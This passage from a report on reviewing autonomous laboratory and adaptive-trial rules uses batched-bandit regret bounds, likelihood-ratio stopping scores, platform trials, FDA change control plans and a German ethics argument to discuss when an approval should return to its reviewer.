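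Nobody reported an injury from Snapp and Brown's changes, and a newer model may well be safer. But the investigator at Rennes shared responsibility for choosing each dose, and BIAL had to submit a change of investigator for approval. A laboratory that replaces the model choosing its experiments makes a comparable change, yet many forms of policy approval would not require it to tell anyone.

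## When approval should come back to the reviewer

A reviewer can close some of these gaps by approving a rule for one stretch of a campaign and then reviewing it again, but it is difficult to choose how long the stretch should be. Frequent checkpoints bring back the delays of individual approval. With too few checkpoints, the reviewer ends up like the French agency in January 2016, relying on a judgement made six months earlier.

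### What each checkpoint is worth

Suppose a laboratory will run 10,000 reactions, choosing one of two catalysts each time, and wants as much product as possible. The catalysts' average yields differ by at most 1 unit per reaction, and individual yields vary by about 1 unit. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. The laboratory's regret is its expected shortfall in product compared with using the better catalyst every time.

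Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, divided such a campaign into $M$ batches. Choices within a batch may depend only on results from earlier batches. Over $T$ reactions, the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can guarantee grows as

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Without those factors, the figures for 10,000 reactions are as follows.

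| Batches | Worst-case loss | Checkpoints fall after reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | none |
| 2 | 464 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 | 193 and 2,683 |
| 4 | 136 | 136, 1,585 and 5,412 |
| Unlimited revision | 100 | every reaction |

The first checkpoint removes about 95% of the loss, and the third reduces it by only 57 units. This is because the laboratory can detect large differences between the catalysts early, and small ones add little loss per reaction. After $n$ reactions, the laboratory can usually detect a difference of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

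In the three-batch schedule, the first 193 reactions can lose at most 193 units. By then the laboratory will probably have noticed any difference much above 0.072. A smaller one can cost about 179 units over the next 2,490 reactions. After the second checkpoint, the largest difference likely to remain hidden is about 0.019, which costs about 141 units over the last 7,317 reactions. The schedule comes from keeping these losses at roughly the same level $a$:

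$$t_1 = a, \qquad t_m = a\sqrt{t_{m-1}}.$$

Evenly spaced checkpoints do much worse. With three equal batches, the first batch alone could lose 3,333 units. Matching the loss of 193 would take about 52 equal batches.

Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations with two options that differed by 0.1. With normally distributed results and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, their schedule with five batches did better than UCB2, a standard algorithm that used about 50 batches. UCB2 did better in most of their other comparisons.

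Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the theory to any number of options. With $K$ catalysts, the worst-case loss is about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large. They also found that choosing each checkpoint based on the results so far gains the laboratory almost nothing over long campaigns. Their proof is of little use for short campaigns because it leaves room for an improvement of up to about $M^2$, which would be ninefold for three batches. They did not know whether any of that improvement is achievable.

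A laboratory needs more checkpoints to get close to the minimum loss for the actual difference between its catalysts, not just for the worst case. On that stricter measure, using four batches can multiply the loss by about $10{,}000^{1/4} = 10$. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of batches proportional to $\log T$ is enough to remove all but a constant factor. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so this still requires far fewer than 10,000 reviews.

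Later work has found similar patterns in harder problems. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) surveys algorithms for problems where the best choice depends on the circumstances of each trial. Several need only about $\log\log T$ updates. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds a similar threshold, below which batching unavoidably worsens performance.

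These figures fit a reviewer who approves a fixed list for each stretch. They are probably too pessimistic for a reviewer who approves an adaptive rule, because the software can keep learning between reviews.

### Drift, delay and danger

The schedule in the table assumes that the laboratory picks the review dates, but committees often meet when they can. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, studied checkpoints imposed by someone else. When the options have fixed average yields, the difficulty of a schedule depends on its largest ratio of batch length to the number of earlier results. If no batch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, the loss stays near that of unlimited revision, apart from logarithmic factors. Ten reviews, after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 5,120 reactions, would meet this condition.

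The assumption of fixed averages matters a great deal. Qiao and Wu also considered problems in which the losses can change over time in any pattern. The loss, measured against the best single choice in hindsight, then grows with

$$\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_M^2},$$

where $b_j$ is the length of batch $j$. For a given number of batches, equal lengths now give the smallest figure, which is $T/\sqrt{M}$. Four equal batches of our 10,000 reactions give 5,000, and reducing the figure to 200 takes 2,500 batches. A catalyst that slowly loses activity is unlikely to behave as badly as this worst case. Still, a laboratory whose materials or instruments drift shouldn't rely on three checkpoints that come mostly at the start.

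The theory is also based on the number of reactions and leaves out the time a review takes. If a robot runs 100 reactions a day and each review stops it for five days, three reviews add 15 days to a 100-day campaign, and ten add 50. In a medical example from Perchet and colleagues, researchers must wait six months for each batch of results. Their schedule would take 1.5 years, while UCB2 could use 56 batches and take 28 years.

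The figures also don't measure safety, so a safety officer needs other reasons to call a campaign back for review. The theory adds up small losses of product, so a good later batch can make up for a bad early one, but no later batch can make up for an injury. The best schedule for learning may also be a poor one for safety. In the four-batch version, the last 4,588 reactions run without a checkpoint, and by then seals have worn and waste has accumulated.

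### What should bring the campaign back

A reviewer could ask to see the temperature search again for any of four reasons.

| Trigger | In the temperature search | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A number of experiments | After 2 experiments | A hazard in the first 2 |
| A boundary | Before any setting above 12 | A hazard at setting 12 or below |
| A change to the rule | Before anyone fits a hotter heater | A hazard that the original rule can reach |
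| An improbable result | If a reaction that worked at 8 fails at 4 | A hazard that leaves no trace in the results |

A count of experiments is the easiest trigger to administer, and an agent can't avoid it by misreading its results. It is usually better than a date, because work can run faster or slower than planned. *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* (Kaizer, Belli and colleagues, 2023) describes PARAMEDIC2, a trial of epinephrine for cardiac arrest that had ten interim analyses three months apart. Recruitment was slower and survival lower than expected, and the trial missed a chance to stop early for benefit. If a laboratory buys a faster robot, on the other hand, more experiments will run between review dates.

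The count that triggers a return to the reviewer should be of finished results. NOTACS, an oxygen-therapy trial in the same review, schedules its interim analysis after at least 300 patients have had 90 days of follow-up. At Rennes, a checkpoint that counted only the doses given would have left the reviewer as poorly informed as the trial team.

Asking for approval only when an experiment would cross a set boundary uses the reviewer's time more selectively. If the boundary is setting 12 and all 16 answers are equally likely, bisection crosses it in only a quarter of campaigns. When it does, the reviewer can see that the reaction worked at 8 and 12. However, someone has to know in advance where the danger begins in order to set the boundary.

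The rule should go back to the reviewer when the model, its instructions, its tools or the approved limits change. In Toronto, the researcher raised the injection limit outside the approval step, so checking only the model's version number would have missed the change.

### Results that the approval did not expect

An approval often depends on a world model, such as the assumption that if a reaction works at one setting, it works at all lower ones. If later results look improbable under that model, the reviewer has a reason to reconsider the approval, even if the laboratory has followed the rule exactly.

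A campaign can easily avoid producing such results, as bisection does. After a success at 8, bisection never tests a lower setting. Each of its 16 possible patterns of results fits one of the 16 answers, so no pattern can reveal that the assumption was wrong. To detect the error, the laboratory would have to add a run that would be unnecessary if the assumption were true, such as one at setting 4 after a success at 8.

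When results are random, the reviewer needs a threshold for how unlikely they must be before approval comes back. Suppose the reviewer approved a campaign on the understanding that each run has a 5% chance of a pressure spike. One spike would hardly be surprising. But a trigger that responds only to single results with a probability below 1% would never respond to a spike, however many occurred. Where results vary continuously, such a trigger would also produce false alarms that add up over a long campaign.

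A running score works better. The laboratory names an alternative that would worry the reviewer, say a 20% chance of a spike, and multiplies together how much better the alternative predicted each result:

$$S_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{alternative}}(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t)}{P_{\text{approved}}(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t)}.$$

Each run with a spike multiplies the score by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each run without one multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The campaign returns to the reviewer if the score reaches 100. Suppose spikes occur in runs 4, 9, 11, 12 and 15.

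| After run | Spikes so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 12 | 4 | 65 |
| 15 | 5 | 184 |

The campaign stops after run 15. If the approved model gives the right probability for every run, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the campaign lasts and however the software chooses its experiments. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also supported the guardrail in Proposition 4.5.

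If the true chance of a spike is 20%, the score takes a little under 40 runs on average to reach 100, which means seven or eight spikes. A reviewer who can't tolerate that many should either lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or stop at the second spike.

The score can detect only the kinds of trouble that the alternative describes. It also needs a world model that makes confident predictions, because a spike is little evidence against a model that gave it a 50% chance. Laboratories run exploratory campaigns partly to find surprises, so if the trigger covered product yield, the reviewer would have to return whenever the search succeeded. The trigger should probably cover only the measurements on which the safety argument depends, such as pressure and heat.

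### New treatments in platform trials

A platform trial tests several treatments for one condition, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. Its reviewers can approve some of these changes in advance. Kaizer and colleagues describe the same kind of advance approval in ESETT, a non-platform trial of three drugs for prolonged seizures. ESETT divided its first 300 participants equally among the drugs, then assigned a larger share of new participants to the drugs that seemed more promising. The original design included the rule for updating these shares, so nobody had to approve each update separately.

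Adding a treatment to a platform trial normally means amending the protocol and returning to the regulator and the ethics committee. The trial's algorithm may determine when there is room for another treatment, but the original reviewers cannot have assessed the side effects of a drug nobody had yet proposed. In the terms used for laboratories, a new treatment enlarges the rule's reachable set, whereas new allocation proportions only change how often the rule selects experiments already in that set.

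Under the same distinction, laboratory software could spend more of its budget on promising reagents without further approval, but would need approval before ordering a new one. The distinction is less reliable when the danger comes from quantity. Spending the whole budget on one approved reagent could fill a waste drum with it, so the reviewer may also need to limit the total quantity.

### Change plans for AI-enabled medical devices

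Medical device regulators have the most detailed rules about when a change to AI software needs a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without another marketing submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

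FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The device must keep its intended use. The plan should state how often updates are expected and whether software or people will apply them. For automatic updates, FDA suggests limiting what the software may change.

If the manufacturer retrains a model as planned but the new version misses its performance target, releasing it would depart from the plan and would probably require a new submission, even though the plan lists this type of change. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, but a later submission should summarise them so that reviewers know the current state of the device.

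One FDA rule guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan. They can use a changed version for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A laboratory could likewise test each new model against the last version its reviewer approved. If it instead tested each model against the previous version and allowed a 5% loss of safety margin, ten updates that each lost 2% would all pass, even though together they would lose about 18%.

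Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, shows how a plan works in practice. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Its developers also had to keep any one patient's data from appearing in both training and testing, and check that the update was no worse for particular subgroups. They could make the update without a new premarket submission.

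Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of the 43 plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a way of notifying users. Some of the missing elements may be in the plans but left out of public reports.

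Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers haven't been identified. One possible barrier is that manufacturers can't describe their future changes specifically enough. If so, laboratories that explore new chemistry would find it even harder to describe theirs.

These rules offer limited help to a laboratory that wants to swap its language model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted model replacement. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed the definition must be. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for comments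 on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI.

### The German objection to a single vote

Paul (2020), a medical ethicist in Mainz, argues in *Studien zu neuen Immuntherapien* that the usual forms of ethics approval don't fit complex adaptive trials. His examples are cancer trials that may open and close treatment groups, alter doses and change the criteria for admitting patients. A single vote at the start can't fully cover changes whose risks nobody yet knows. A series of amendments doesn't work well either, because each major change can alter the balance of risk and benefit, and therefore what patients need to know before they consent.

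Paul's legal argument is based on the German Medicines Act, which in 2020 allowed a trial only if, and for as long as, its foreseeable risks were medically justifiable given the expected benefits. He says that nobody can foresee the risks of a complex adaptive trial at the start, so reviewers have to reassess them as it proceeds. In his view, a favourable vote can cover only a well-defined and fully known procedure.

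He proposes partial approvals that last until a planned interim analysis, with continuing ethical oversight. The committees that already monitor data and safety could also provide that oversight. Bird and colleagues wanted something similar after the Rennes trial.

Paul's standard seems too strict for simple rules. A reviewer can know every step that bisection might take without knowing which steps it will take, and a trial that chooses between two well-studied doses is similar. His argument is much stronger when the possible changes are open-ended, as with an agent that can order new reagents. Laboratories without human participants can ignore the part about consent, but they still have to decide how far ahead their reviewers can judge the risks.

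Partial approvals also take work, and Paul accepted that German ethics committees would need more resources. Some committee members had suggested treating an adaptive trial as a development programme, because certain follow-on trials qualified for a 14-day review. But that deadline did not apply to cell therapies or drugs containing genetically modified organisms, which Paul expected to become more common in these trials. Their standard review period was 90 days, or up to 180 if the committee consulted outside experts. A laboratory with an equally slow committee would need to request its next approval well before the current stretch ended, so the reviewer would judge the request without the latest results.
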